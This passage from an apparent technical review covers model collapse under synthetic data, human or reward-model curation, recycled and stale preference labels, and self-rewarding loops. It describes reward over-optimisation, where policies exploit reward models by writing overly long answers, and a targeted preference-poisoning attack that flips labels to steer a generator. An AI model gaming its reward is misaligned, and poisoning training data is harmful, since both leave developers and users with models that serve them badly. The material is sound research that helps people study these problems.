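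These numbers deserve little weight because the paper contradicts itself. It describes the losses at 20 percent synthetic data as no more than 3 percent, but the mathematics score fell by 5 percent of its starting value and the programming score by 7 percent. Two tables give different mathematics accuracies after the first round at 30 percent synthetic data, 19.3 percent and 23.8 percent. The paper's proposed formula for the safe share at each model size gives about 16 percent for the 12-billion-parameter model, but the text gives 27 percent.

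Du and colleagues ran at most three rounds, and the mixing tests by Kazdan and colleagues and by Ashok and May covered only one. Experiments this short can miss most of the damage when the synthetic share is high. In the earlier example of a loop whose models all add the same systematic error, a synthetic share of 20 percent puts the training data off by 0.2 times that error in the first round and 0.25 times in the long run, so one round shows most of the effect. With a share of 90 percent, the data is off by 0.9 times the error in the first round and 9 times in the long run.

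The safe share also depends on how much data there is and how good the synthetic part is. In the worked regression, suppose a developer will accept an error up to a tenth higher than the same number of real examples would give. The largest acceptable synthetic share is then:

| Gap between synthetic and real labels (c²) | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
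| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10% | 1% |

The allowable synthetic share rises tenfold if the generator's squared error is a hundred times smaller, and falls to a tenth if the training set is a hundred times larger. A percentage from a small fine-tuning experiment therefore can't be carried over to training on web text. The table also assumes that the developer could have used real examples instead. Someone with 100 human examples and no way to get more may gain from a set that is 90 percent synthetic, as in the calculation above.

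The amount of synthetic data that does harm can also depend on the measure. On CoQA, BLEU dropped from 44.5 to 18.2 when the last human examples were removed, but another of Ashok and May's measures, which checks whether either the model's answer or the reference answer contains the other, stayed at 58.2. The synthetic answers in these datasets were longer than the human ones, so the model may still have found the right answer but added extra words. On ROPES and QAConv both measures fell, so length can't explain everything. The CoQA result suggests keeping some human examples for a product that needs short, exact answers. It gives much less reason to pay for them if the right answer only has to appear somewhere in the reply.

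## What changes when people or a reward model select the synthetic data

Most of the loops described so far add unfiltered model output to the next training set. In practice, people often choose among the outputs first. The image dataset JourneyDB, for example, collects only the Midjourney pictures that users picked from a set of four and enlarged. Each choice among four adds at most two bits of human information. These choices can improve a model without any new human writing or photographs. They also push every generation in the same direction, so a model can lose variety much faster than it would from sampling error.

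### How repeated choices change a model

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, treat curation as a choice among K candidates from the latest model. Each output x has a reward r(x), and the chooser picks it with a probability proportional to e^r(x), its selection weight. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model learns to reproduce the chosen outputs. If it learns them perfectly and K is very large, then

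new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / average weight under the old model

Outputs with above-average weight become more common and the others become rarer. The change is smaller when there are few candidates, because an output can be selected only if it is among them. With K candidates, an output's probability can grow at most K-fold in one round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that when the loop trains only on selected output, the average selection weight rises in every round until it reaches the maximum. The rise is at least proportional to the variance of the weights, and this variance falls to zero. Eventually, only the outputs tied for the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to one another.

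With many candidates, t rounds of selection produce the same distribution as maximising reward with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens every round. Users who pick their favourite pictures therefore train the model much as a reward model would, even though nobody has built a reward model or recorded the rejected pictures.

If every training set also includes real data, the average weight still ends up higher than in the real data, but the model's distance from the real distribution stays bounded. The proof requires the synthetic share of the training set to be less than 1/K, where K is the number of options in each choice, so less than a quarter for a choice among four. A simpler guarantee holds for any synthetic share. If a share f of every training set comes from the original distribution, each output keeps at least f times its original probability, however the synthetic data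 is selected.

### An example with two outputs

In a simple example, a model has two equally likely outputs, A and B. A has twice B's selection weight, and the chooser sees many candidates. If the model trains only on synthetic data, A's odds double every round, from 1 to 1 at the start to 32 to 1, or 97 percent, after five rounds. With only two candidates per choice, A would reach 86 percent after five rounds, because in many pairs both candidates are the same.

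If half of each training set comes from the original 50/50 data and A's current share is p, its next share is

½ × ½ + ½ × 2p / (1 + p)

This equals p when p is about 0.64, so A settles at 64 percent. A general formula from Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, gives the same value. The table shows A's share under other schemes:

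| Training set | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected output only | 67% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% original data | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| 50% original data | 58% | 64% | 64% |
| 90% original data | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Accumulate, with batches as large as the original dataset | 58% | 72% | 100% |

Accumulation does not protect B in the last row, because selection is a systematic error that shifts every batch towards A, and the original data become too small a part of the pool to offset this shift. B's share falls slowly, to about 8 percent after 100 rounds and a little under 3 percent after 1,000.

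A fixed share of human data in every round also has less effect here than in the bell-curve theory, where any constant share of fresh data eventually removes the first model's error. Here it only determines where the two forces balance. When the human share is small, B's final share nearly equals it: about 9.5 percent with 10 percent original data, and about 1 percent with 1 percent original data.

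Whether this shift towards A is damage depends on the target distribution. If the model should reproduce what people write, the original 50/50 split is correct and selection distorts it, but the shift is the purpose of selection if the model should produce what people like best.

### Selection and real data in image generators

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs divided equally into ten classes. In each round, their generator made 50,000 images, and a classifier standing in for people selected 2,500 of them for training. When the classifier favoured images that looked like airplanes, the generator was making almost only airplanes within ten rounds.

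They then rewarded images for the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became steadily more uneven. When two thirds of each training set was real data, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average confidence still rose before levelling off.

Wei and colleagues added the possibility that users come to like what the model shows them. In their simulation on the same photographs, when users started out preferring airplanes, over 95 percent of the generator's images were airplanes by round 20. With a different starting preference, the generator moved towards cats instead. With 90 percent real images in each training set, the class shares stayed nearly equal from either starting point. Their theorem that all starting points lead to the same outcome requires much more restrictive conditions than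 this experiment. Even for users with almost no preferences, it covers only synthetic shares below one sixth.

They also tested which real images a developer should add to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks above 8 percent each while users favoured airplanes. When the real images were spread evenly over the ten classes, all four were below 8 percent at round 20 if half of each training set was real, and above it if 80 percent was real. A mix with more real images of those four classes also kept them above 8 percent, with real images making up only a third of the training set, at two thirds of the assumed collection cost. A developer who knows which classes the selector neglects can therefore use less human data.

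### When choosers disagree

So far, every chooser has had the same preferences. Suppose instead that 60 percent of them give A twice B's weight and 40 percent do the reverse. With many candidates and no real data, A settles at 80 percent. B still disappears if two thirds or more of the choosers prefer A at these weights. Stronger preferences better protect the minority's favourite. If each group weights its favourite ten to one, A settles at 62 percent with the same 60/40 split.

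*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. It assumes that each preference has its own region of best outputs and that everything outside these regions loses probability in every round. The more sharply the preferences differ, the closer the model's final mix comes to the share of the selecting done by each preference. Variety survives only among the favourites, so an unusual sentence that neither group prefers disappears, as it would with a single preference.

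Their CIFAR-10 experiment used the same setup as Ferbach and colleagues. When selection favoured one class, the generator's output was about as varied as a single class. With two equally frequent preferences, it was as varied as three equally common classes, and with five preferences, as varied as about five. Image quality improved as well. When two preferences were split 30/70, however, the output was again only as varied as a single class, so the minority preference had almost no effect on the final mix.

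A reward model can lose a minority that direct choices would have kept, because it averages out disagreement. In the 60/40 example, A wins 53 percent of direct comparisons with B, and a single reward model fitted to these comparisons gives A 1.14 times the weight of B. If the developer then selects data with this model, A gains in every round and eventually replaces B.

### How accurate a selector must be

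Selection can also mean checking answers instead of expressing taste. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study questions with two possible answers, where a model writes the labels and a verifier decides which ones to keep. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. For a certain family of data distributions, including two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, they prove that a model trained on unlimited selected data becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

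1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Above this breakdown point, the model learns exactly the wrong answers. Staying below it means that most of the kept labels are correct. Without a verifier, ψ equals φ, so the generator can be wrong up to half the time. A verifier that keeps 90 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones raises the limit to 75 percent. If the generator is wrong 60 percent of the time, two thirds of the labels this verifier keeps will be correct.

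Real training sets are finite, so Feng and colleagues also ran simulations. A perfect verifier made synthetic data as useful as clean data. When the verifier was a decision rule tilted 15 degrees from the true one, results were best with around 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more. A larger dataset reduces random error, but the model also learns the verifier's mistakes more precisely.

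Their second test used a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. After training on 200,000 examples, it came within 1 percent of the right answer on 20 percent of problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was right for 60 percent of the problems, but the candidate it ranked as most probable was right for only 19 percent, so its own ranking often failed to pick out a good answer it had produced.

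The researchers trained new transformers on up to 10 million of the original model's answers. Without selection, the new models were worse than the original even with 50 times as much data. Perfect verification nearly doubled the accuracy. With imperfect verifiers that kept every right answer and some wrong ones, the new model began to beat the original at a breakdown point of about 0.65, when the verifier accepted just over half of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues consider this close to the theory's prediction, but with an error rate of 80 percent the predicted threshold would be 0.80. The theory assumes only two possible answers, which may make it too strict for this task, because wrong eigenvalues can differ, whereas wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are all the same.

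In the third test, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 learned to summarise news from about 38,000 articles with professionally written summaries. It then summarised all 307,000 articles in the collection, and the researchers compared ways of choosing which summaries to train on. The best method kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Training on the top eighth gave a better model than training on the full set of human summaries. However, this method needed a human summary of every article, so it reduced the amount of training data but not the amount of human writing required.

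The other selectors had no access to the human summaries. When Llama 2 kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, the resulting model beat the original. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was no better than chance at selecting among Llama 2's. Feng and colleagues explain that the result depends on how the selector's errors relate to the generator's, as well as on the selector's skill at the task. They recommend estimating φ and ψ on a sample before training, which requires some trusted answers. Llama 2's success at selecting its own output was also partly due to the extra human-written articles, which were not in its first training set.

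All three tests covered a single round of selection. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies many rounds of retraining on synthetic data filtered by a verifier. Filtering reduces random error at first, but in the long run the estimate converges to the value the verifier treats as correct, so the model inherits the verifier's bias.

### Choices that misrepresent users

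Selection may be biased by who does the choosing. The LAION-Aesthetics image datasets include synthetic pictures selected by a reward model trained on ratings from a collection called Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. Ferbach and colleagues point out that, according to the collection's own documentation, the raters were not diverse and came mostly from rich, educated Western populations. Each round of training on such pictures would move a generator closer to that group's taste.

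Choosers can also deliberately pick bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical company that pays people to do this on a rival's platform. In the two-output example, suppose 20 percent of choosers always pick B and the rest still give A twice B's weight. A's share then settles at 60 percent instead of rising to 100 percent. B keeps the other 40 percent, which is twice the percentage of dishonest choosers.

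Wei and Zhang show that the effect of dishonest choosers depends on whether they tend to favour the outputs that real users like, as measured by the covariance between the genuine and false selection weights. The users' average reward still rises if the covariance is positive, but may fluctuate or fall if it is negative.

In the test, simulated users had a fixed order of preference over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with airplanes first. The generator made 50,000 images per round, and a reward model selected 25,000 of them for training. The attacker could flip the labels on 20 percent of the preference pairs. Random flips weakened the generator's shift towards the users' favourites, though the results varied a lot between runs. A targeted attack was much more effective. The attacker first used data from its own customers to learn what users liked, then looked for the flips that would turn the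 learned reward most strongly against those preferences while keeping the change hard to detect. The generator ended up making mostly images from the users' least favourite classes. The same type of attack worked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Adding real photographs in various proportions moved the class shares back towards those of the original dataset, but not towards what users preferred. This is expected, because the photographs contain all ten classes equally and no information about which ones people like. Retaining human data of this kind can limit how far an attack moves the model, but restoring the users' preferences would take honest choices, which a developer cannot easily identify. Wei and Zhang warn that filtering out unusual choices could also remove the genuine preferences of minorities.

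No one has shown that the attack works this well against a real company. The experiment used simulated preferences, and the attacker knew what fraction of its false choices would reach the training set. The experiment still shows that the share of false labels is a poor measure of the risk, because making 20 percent of the labels false did far more damage when the attacker chose them carefully.

### Models that train on each other's selected output

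Honest choices can also mislead a model if they come from another model's users. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that each train on real data and on selected output from both. They prove that the pair settles into a stable state if each training set contains enough real data, but that state may not suit either group of users. The proof of stability relies on standard loss-function assumptions that neural networks do not strictly meet.

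In the main experiment, two diffusion models generated CIFAR-10 images. The first model's simulated users preferred warm colours and the second's preferred cool ones. Each training set had 8,000 images, half of them real and half selected synthetic images. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the first model's set in every round, which raised the selected share from 50 to 60 percent, and compared the models after 54 rounds.

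When at most 30 percent of the first model's synthetic images came from the second model, the extra selected images made the first model's output warmer, as its users wanted. In a setting where the second model supplied a larger share, the extra images made the first model's output less suited to its users. When all of the second model's selected images came from the first model, extra selection for warm colours tended to move the second model further from what its own users wanted. When the two models depended heavily on each other, the output of both suited their users poorly, and extra selection made little difference.

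According to the paper's mathematical argument, more selection can backfire even if the selected data by itself would move a model in the right direction. The second model changes in response, which in turn affects the first. In the paper's small text-and-image example, the calculated equilibrium does shift the wrong way, but the coupling is so strong that repeated training would move the two models away from it. The example therefore doesn't show where they would end up. In a simulation with bell curves, which is better evidence, extra selection for one model improved that model and, at strong coupling, made the other worse.

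The researchers also trained two copies of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, one to summarise long articles and one to paraphrase short texts. Each copy trained only on synthetic material from the other's domain. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, although each improved, by its own standard, on the other's kind of text. Selected data that does not match a model's intended use may therefore have no visible effect on its developer's test results.

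A developer who collects selected output from the web usually doesn't know who selected it or by what criteria. Selection keeps a model aligned with the people it should serve only to the extent that the selector reflects their preferences. In large training loops the selector is usually a reward model, and its scores can match those preferences less closely as the policy changes.

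## How a reward model loses touch with human judgement

A reward model that starts out accurate can still drift from the human judgements it is meant to predict. One cause is recycled labels: if a model trained on AI labels produces the labels for its successor, a small bias can grow from round to round. The other is stale labels. Even if people made every comparison in the training set, the reward model can become less accurate as the policy starts producing responses unlike any they compared.

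### Recycled labels

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out how far a bias can grow when models label part of the data for later models. Their main example is a photo-tagging program. Some users tag their pictures by hand, others accept the program's tags, and the next version trains on both sets of tags. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples labelled by the latest model, and all the earlier data stay in the training set.

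The bias can be any average over inputs and labels. For preference pairs, it could be the percentage of pairs in which the longer response wins. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated, with error δ, if the bias of a model's labels differs on average by at most δ from the bias of the labels it learned from. This has to hold for every possible way of labelling the same kinds of inputs. They then prove that, after any number of rounds,

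bias of the model's labels − bias of the human labels ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

in either direction. If h is the human share of each new batch, the limit is δ/h, or twice the calibration error when half the new labels come from people and ten times when a tenth do. The theorem also assumes that the calibration error doesn't rise as the dataset grows, and that the inputs come from the same distribution in every round. The second assumption is reasonable for photographs, since a tagging program hardly affects what people photograph. It fails for a reward model whose policy keeps changing.

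A toy model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose people choose the longer response in half of all pairs, each round of AI labelling raises that rate by one percentage point, and each new reward model learns the average of its training labels. The bias then builds up like the repeated systematic error in the fresh-data loop. If a share h of the training labels comes from people, the bias of those training labels settles at (1 − h)/h points, which is 1 point when h is 50 percent and 9 points when h is 10 percent. Without human labels, the bias grows without limit. Once the bias has settled, the reward model's own labels are one point more biased than its training labels, so their bias is 1/h points, the maximum that the theorem allows for δ = 1.

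Keeping all the earlier labels leads to the same limit, but much more slowly. The table shows the bias of the training labels in percentage points, starting from an unbiased human dataset as large as each later batch:

| Human share of each new batch | Newest batch only, round 10 | All batches kept, round 10 | All batches kept, round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
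| 10% | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 99 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | none |

After 100 rounds of accumulation, a developer who adds 1 percent human labels is hardly better off than one who adds none. The difference would become large only after far more rounds than anyone will ever run.

The toy model is unrealistic in several ways. A bias of 99 points is impossible when starting from 50 percent, so the added bias must shrink as the percentage nears 100. A developer may also change judges, and a new judge could have a different or even opposite bias. Human labels are biased too, but the toy model sets their bias to zero. It also assumes that people and models label the same kinds of pairs. If people label only medical questions and a model labels everything else, the reward model can learn both patterns instead of averaging them.

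### Labels that hide disagreement

Taori and Hashimoto's calibration condition often fails because a classifier that always picks the most likely label overrepresents the majority. Suppose two thirds of the health workers in a set of photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. Such a classifier will label them all as nurses. If it instead picks labels at random in proportion to its probabilities, it will label two thirds as nurses, and the next training set will keep the same balance.

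Recursive training can also exaggerate human preferences. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B, and a reward model has learned this rate exactly. If the model labels new pairs by always choosing the response with the higher score, A wins every time. When half the labels in the next training set are human and half are AI, A wins 80 percent of the pairs. When only 10 percent are human, A wins 96 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between A and B rises from 0.4 to 1.4 and 3.2, respectively. A policy trained on these scores would have a much stronger incentive to produce A than people's preferences justify.

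Taori and Hashimoto found that the damage depended heavily on calibration. They tested image classifiers on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Accuracy also improved, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

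A dataset of everyday activities gave much worse results. In activities where about 70 percent of the people shown were women, the first model labelled 90 percent of those people as female. This calibration error of 20 points puts the theorem's upper limit above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 95 percent as female when half the new labels were human, and 97 percent when a fifth were.

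They also fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2, with models writing 80 percent of the new text. Under a form of random sampling, the average number of quotation marks per passage, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. Under beam search, which favours likely text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the estimated limit. Overfitting the model to its training data brought the final figure down to 0.8, but perplexity on test text rose from 32 to 599. These models are small and old, and none of them was a reward model. The practical advice still applies to AI labels. A developer can record the AI judge's probabilities, or sample from them, to preserve disagreement among people in the next round.

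### Relevant variables that drop out

Recycled labels can also make a developer discard information that a later model needs. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* studies this in variable screening. When a dataset has thousands of variables, statisticians often keep only those most strongly related to the labels and fit the final model to them. If the labels come from a chain of earlier models, the ranking of variables reflects what those models learned, and a relevant variable can fall below the cut-off.

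The theory uses linear models with fewer training examples than variables. Each model trains only on labels from the one before and uses the smallest weights that fit its data exactly. If the variables are uncorrelated, each round keeps an average of r/p of the remaining signal, where r is the number of examples and p the number of variables. With half as many examples as variables, about a thousandth of the signal is left after ten rounds. The relevant variables still rank higher on average, but by so little that random errors decide the ranking. If there is no labelling noise in the chain, screening ends up choosing variables at random. If it keeps 100 of 1,000 variables, and five of the 1,000 are relevant, the chance of keeping all five is then about 1 in 110,000.

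Correlated variables can cause a worse failure, in which irrelevant variables overtake relevant ones in both the true and the estimated rankings. Collecting more examples with the same recycled labels then only makes the wrong choice more certain.

Adding new human labels after the screening doesn't repair the damage, because the final model is fitted without the variables that the screening dropped. In an experiment on bacterial riboflavin production, with 71 observations of 4,088 gene-expression variables, researchers used recycled labels to choose variables and real labels to fit the final model. Its error was still higher than when they used real labels for both steps.

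Keeping half the labels real and accumulating all the data each helped. Accumulation gave the lowest error of the three schemes when the final model also learned from recycled labels, but the theory gives no general guarantee for accumulation. As the pool grows, the ranking converges to what the first batch of real data could determine. If that batch was too small to rank the variables correctly, adding synthetic batches doesn't help.

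The study used no preference data, and most neural reward models have no separate screening step. The closest parallel is a judge that scores responses on a short list of criteria. Suppose a developer chooses the criteria that best predict earlier AI labels. If the AI judge that produced those labels rarely detected factual errors, accuracy might be left off the list, and human labels collected later could affect only the weights of the criteria on it.

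### Human labels that go stale

A reward model trained only on human labels can still fail when a policy is trained to maximise its score. That training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly by mistake. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold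 model's score.

They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were

gold score with best-of-n = d × (u − v × d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (u − v × ln d)

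where u and v are constants fitted to each reward model and method. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = u/(2v) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after looking at results up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is 5.9. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is 10.

Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the fall in the gold score. A KL penalty only made training stop earlier, without improving the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their settings.

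Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall on their own. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves, and the noise has half the variance of the quality. Selecting for a score one point higher raises the true quality by two thirds of a point on average. The gain is smaller than the rise in score, but it never turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses outside the range of the training pairs. If longer answers were always better in those pairs, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length without limit. In related experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

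The experiment treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so it left out one source of error, the gap between the labels and what people really want. It also used models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

Later work found the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjust the policy to fit preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't stop the labels from going stale. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study found no explicit law for the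 number of preference pairs, so a developer can't use its curves to work out how many labels would be enough.

### New comparisons on the latest policy

The direct remedy for stale labels is to collect human judgements of the policy's current responses. Researchers at Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and policy, and repeated the process. Because training makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected comparisons of responses from several versions of the policy at once.

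They also tested whether the new labels helped because they were new or because there were more of them. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses by early models. Another learned from the same number of comparisons, split equally between responses from the early models, responses that a reward model had selected, and responses from policies trained in the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set. This is strong evidence for fresh labels, because people judged the result and the number of labels was equal, but it rests on one pair of training runs.

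The final reward model predicted 74 percent of people's choices between early responses, 70 percent between selected ones and 67 percent between the newest. Better responses may be harder to tell apart, and the model had trained on data from all three sources, so the decline doesn't prove that it was out of date. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 81 percent of choices when annotators called one response significantly better, but only 55 percent when they called the difference negligible or were unsure.

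The Anthropic project also shows that human labels can leave out important kinds of response. Crowdworkers looking for weaknesses tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two responses. The policy could learn from these labels what to avoid, but they included few good answers to harmful requests. Early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, and the researchers proposed asking people to choose the best response instead.

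While training Llama 2, Meta had annotators write prompts and compare responses in weekly batches, which produced about 1.4 million comparisons. Before each new round of tuning, the developers collected comparisons on the latest version of the chat model, because they expected the reward model's accuracy to drop quickly on responses unlike those it had trained on. They also learned to keep older responses after the third version of the chat model, trained only on selected responses from the second, got worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this.

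### How much refreshing achieves

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels, but they didn't test the estimate. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the gold score rises by

v × d × ln k

compared with a single stage. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69 × v × d, while going from three to four adds only 0.29 × v × d. The calculation assumes that u and v stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances covered in the stages add up. It also shows no benefit for the part of the shortfall that comes from random noise, which new rounds would leave unchanged.

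Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a loop for four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters again replaced the human judges. In each round, it compared responses that the latest policy gave to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models being trained had 70 or 160 million. They ran most settings eight times.

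In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and it became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high divergence, even when the reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts, so up-to-date comparisons helped even though their number had not increased. Training on the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, partly because that set was four times as large. A mixed sample of old and new comparisons, no larger than a single batch, did only slightly better than the newest batch alone.

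Most of the methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts shrinking gains, but this wasn't a clean test of it because the best method restarted the policy from its original weights in every round, so the distances didn't accumulate as the formula assumes. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous policy, the policy failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A new reward model can therefore fail to correct a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one.

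Fresh human comparisons are expensive, so many developers have looked for substitutes. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) still samples responses from the latest policy but replaces the annotators with a preference model trained on public datasets, because most open-source groups can't afford a continuous supply of human labels. The policy's new responses are therefore judged by a model whose human data are fixed.

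More recent methods update the reward model during policy training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, so that it can track changes in the policy without full retraining. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) has the current policy write a group of responses to each prompt, then uses them to adjust the reward model with self-supervision. These methods may help a reward model apply what it has already learned to unfamiliar responses, but they can't supply people's opinions of a new behaviour if the earlier labels contain nothing relevant to it.

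### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding loops, one model writes the responses and labels them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced a version in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them according to written instructions, and trains on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. The improved model then repeats the process. The paper reports that the model became better at both following instructions and judging, so each round could supply better labels for the next. It also predicts that the improvement would level off in realistic use.

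Gains stopped early in these loops. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) notes that both the original self-rewarding model and a related method had shown improvement for no more than three iterations. Its own tests used AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by models that had trained on their own judgements, adjusted for the length of the answers:

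| Starting model | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, already trained with DPO | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |

Zephyr got no better after the first iteration, and Llama 3 lost more in the third than it had gained in the second. The paper's new method, which calculates rewards from the probabilities of a DPO-trained model, also got worse in the third iteration. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every iteration contributed. A language model also judged the benchmark, so the scores can't show whether people's opinion of the answers changed by the same amount.

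One proposed explanation is that the policy improves while the judge does not. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called Meta-Rewarding, which addresses this by having the model also judge its own judgements and training it on the better ones. It also corrects for the tendency to favour long answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning. The model first learns from carefully selected examples of step-by-step solutions and judgements, then compares individual steps in its own work rather than whole answers. Both may make the judge more careful, but neither adds human judgements after the start.

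*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) examines a simple form of self-reward, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. If each round finds the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1, measured from the current model, it squares the odds. The more likely answer rises to 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three.

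If that answer is correct, the model has become more reliable without outside help, but if not, it has become almost certain of a mistake. The model also has little room left to change after three rounds, so a loop that only strengthens existing tendencies should level off quickly. Self-rewarding models that follow written judging instructions can do more, because recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one, but they still depend on what the judge knew at the start.

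### Why keeping old labels isn't enough

Accumulating data slows the growth of bias from recycled labels, and keeping a steady share of human data limits it. Neither result applies to stale labels, because the proofs assume that training and test inputs have the same distribution. A reward model's test inputs are the policy's current responses, which change whenever the policy is trained.

Suppose people have compared 10,000 pairs of answers between 100 and 200 words long and usually preferred the longer one, so the reward model has learned to add one point per 100 words. But people like answers of up to about 300 words and find longer ones tedious. Once the policy starts writing 500-word answers, the reward model predicts an 88 percent chance that people will prefer a 500-word answer to a 300-word one, although most would choose the shorter. Keeping all 10,000 old comparisons doesn't correct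 this, because none of them involves an answer longer than 200 words. Another 10,000 comparisons of the same kind would make the reward model's predictions more confident, but they would still be wrong for long answers.

A hundred human comparisons between 300-word and 500-word answers would expose the mistake. They would make up only 1 percent of the training set, but they would be the only evidence about answers of that length, and a reward model flexible enough to treat long answers differently could learn from them. But suppose the developer had already filled the gap with 10,000 pairs labelled by the old reward model, which chose the longer answer every time. If people chose the shorter answer in 80 of the 100 human comparisons, fewer than 1 percent of all the labels on such pairs would favour the shorter answer, and the next reward model would probably keep rewarding length.

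## How many human labels a reward model needs

Fresh human comparisons can correct a reward model, but they often cost a dollar or more each. How many a developer should buy depends on how biased the cheaper AI labels are.

The worked regression from earlier sections gives a rough idea of the trade-off. With 10 weights and a noise variance of 1, a model trained on n human labels has an error of about 10/n. A model trained on unlimited AI labels has an error of c², the squared gap between the AI's labelling rule and people's. Human labels alone therefore do better once n exceeds 10/c²:

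| Gap between AI and human labels (c²) | Human labels needed to do better | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | $130 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | $1,300 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | $13,000 |

The absolute numbers don't carry over to reward models, which can have billions of weights, but the shapes of the two curves might. If so, AI labels should improve a reward model quickly but soon level off, while human labels should improve it more slowly but for longer.

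### Equal spending on human and synthetic data

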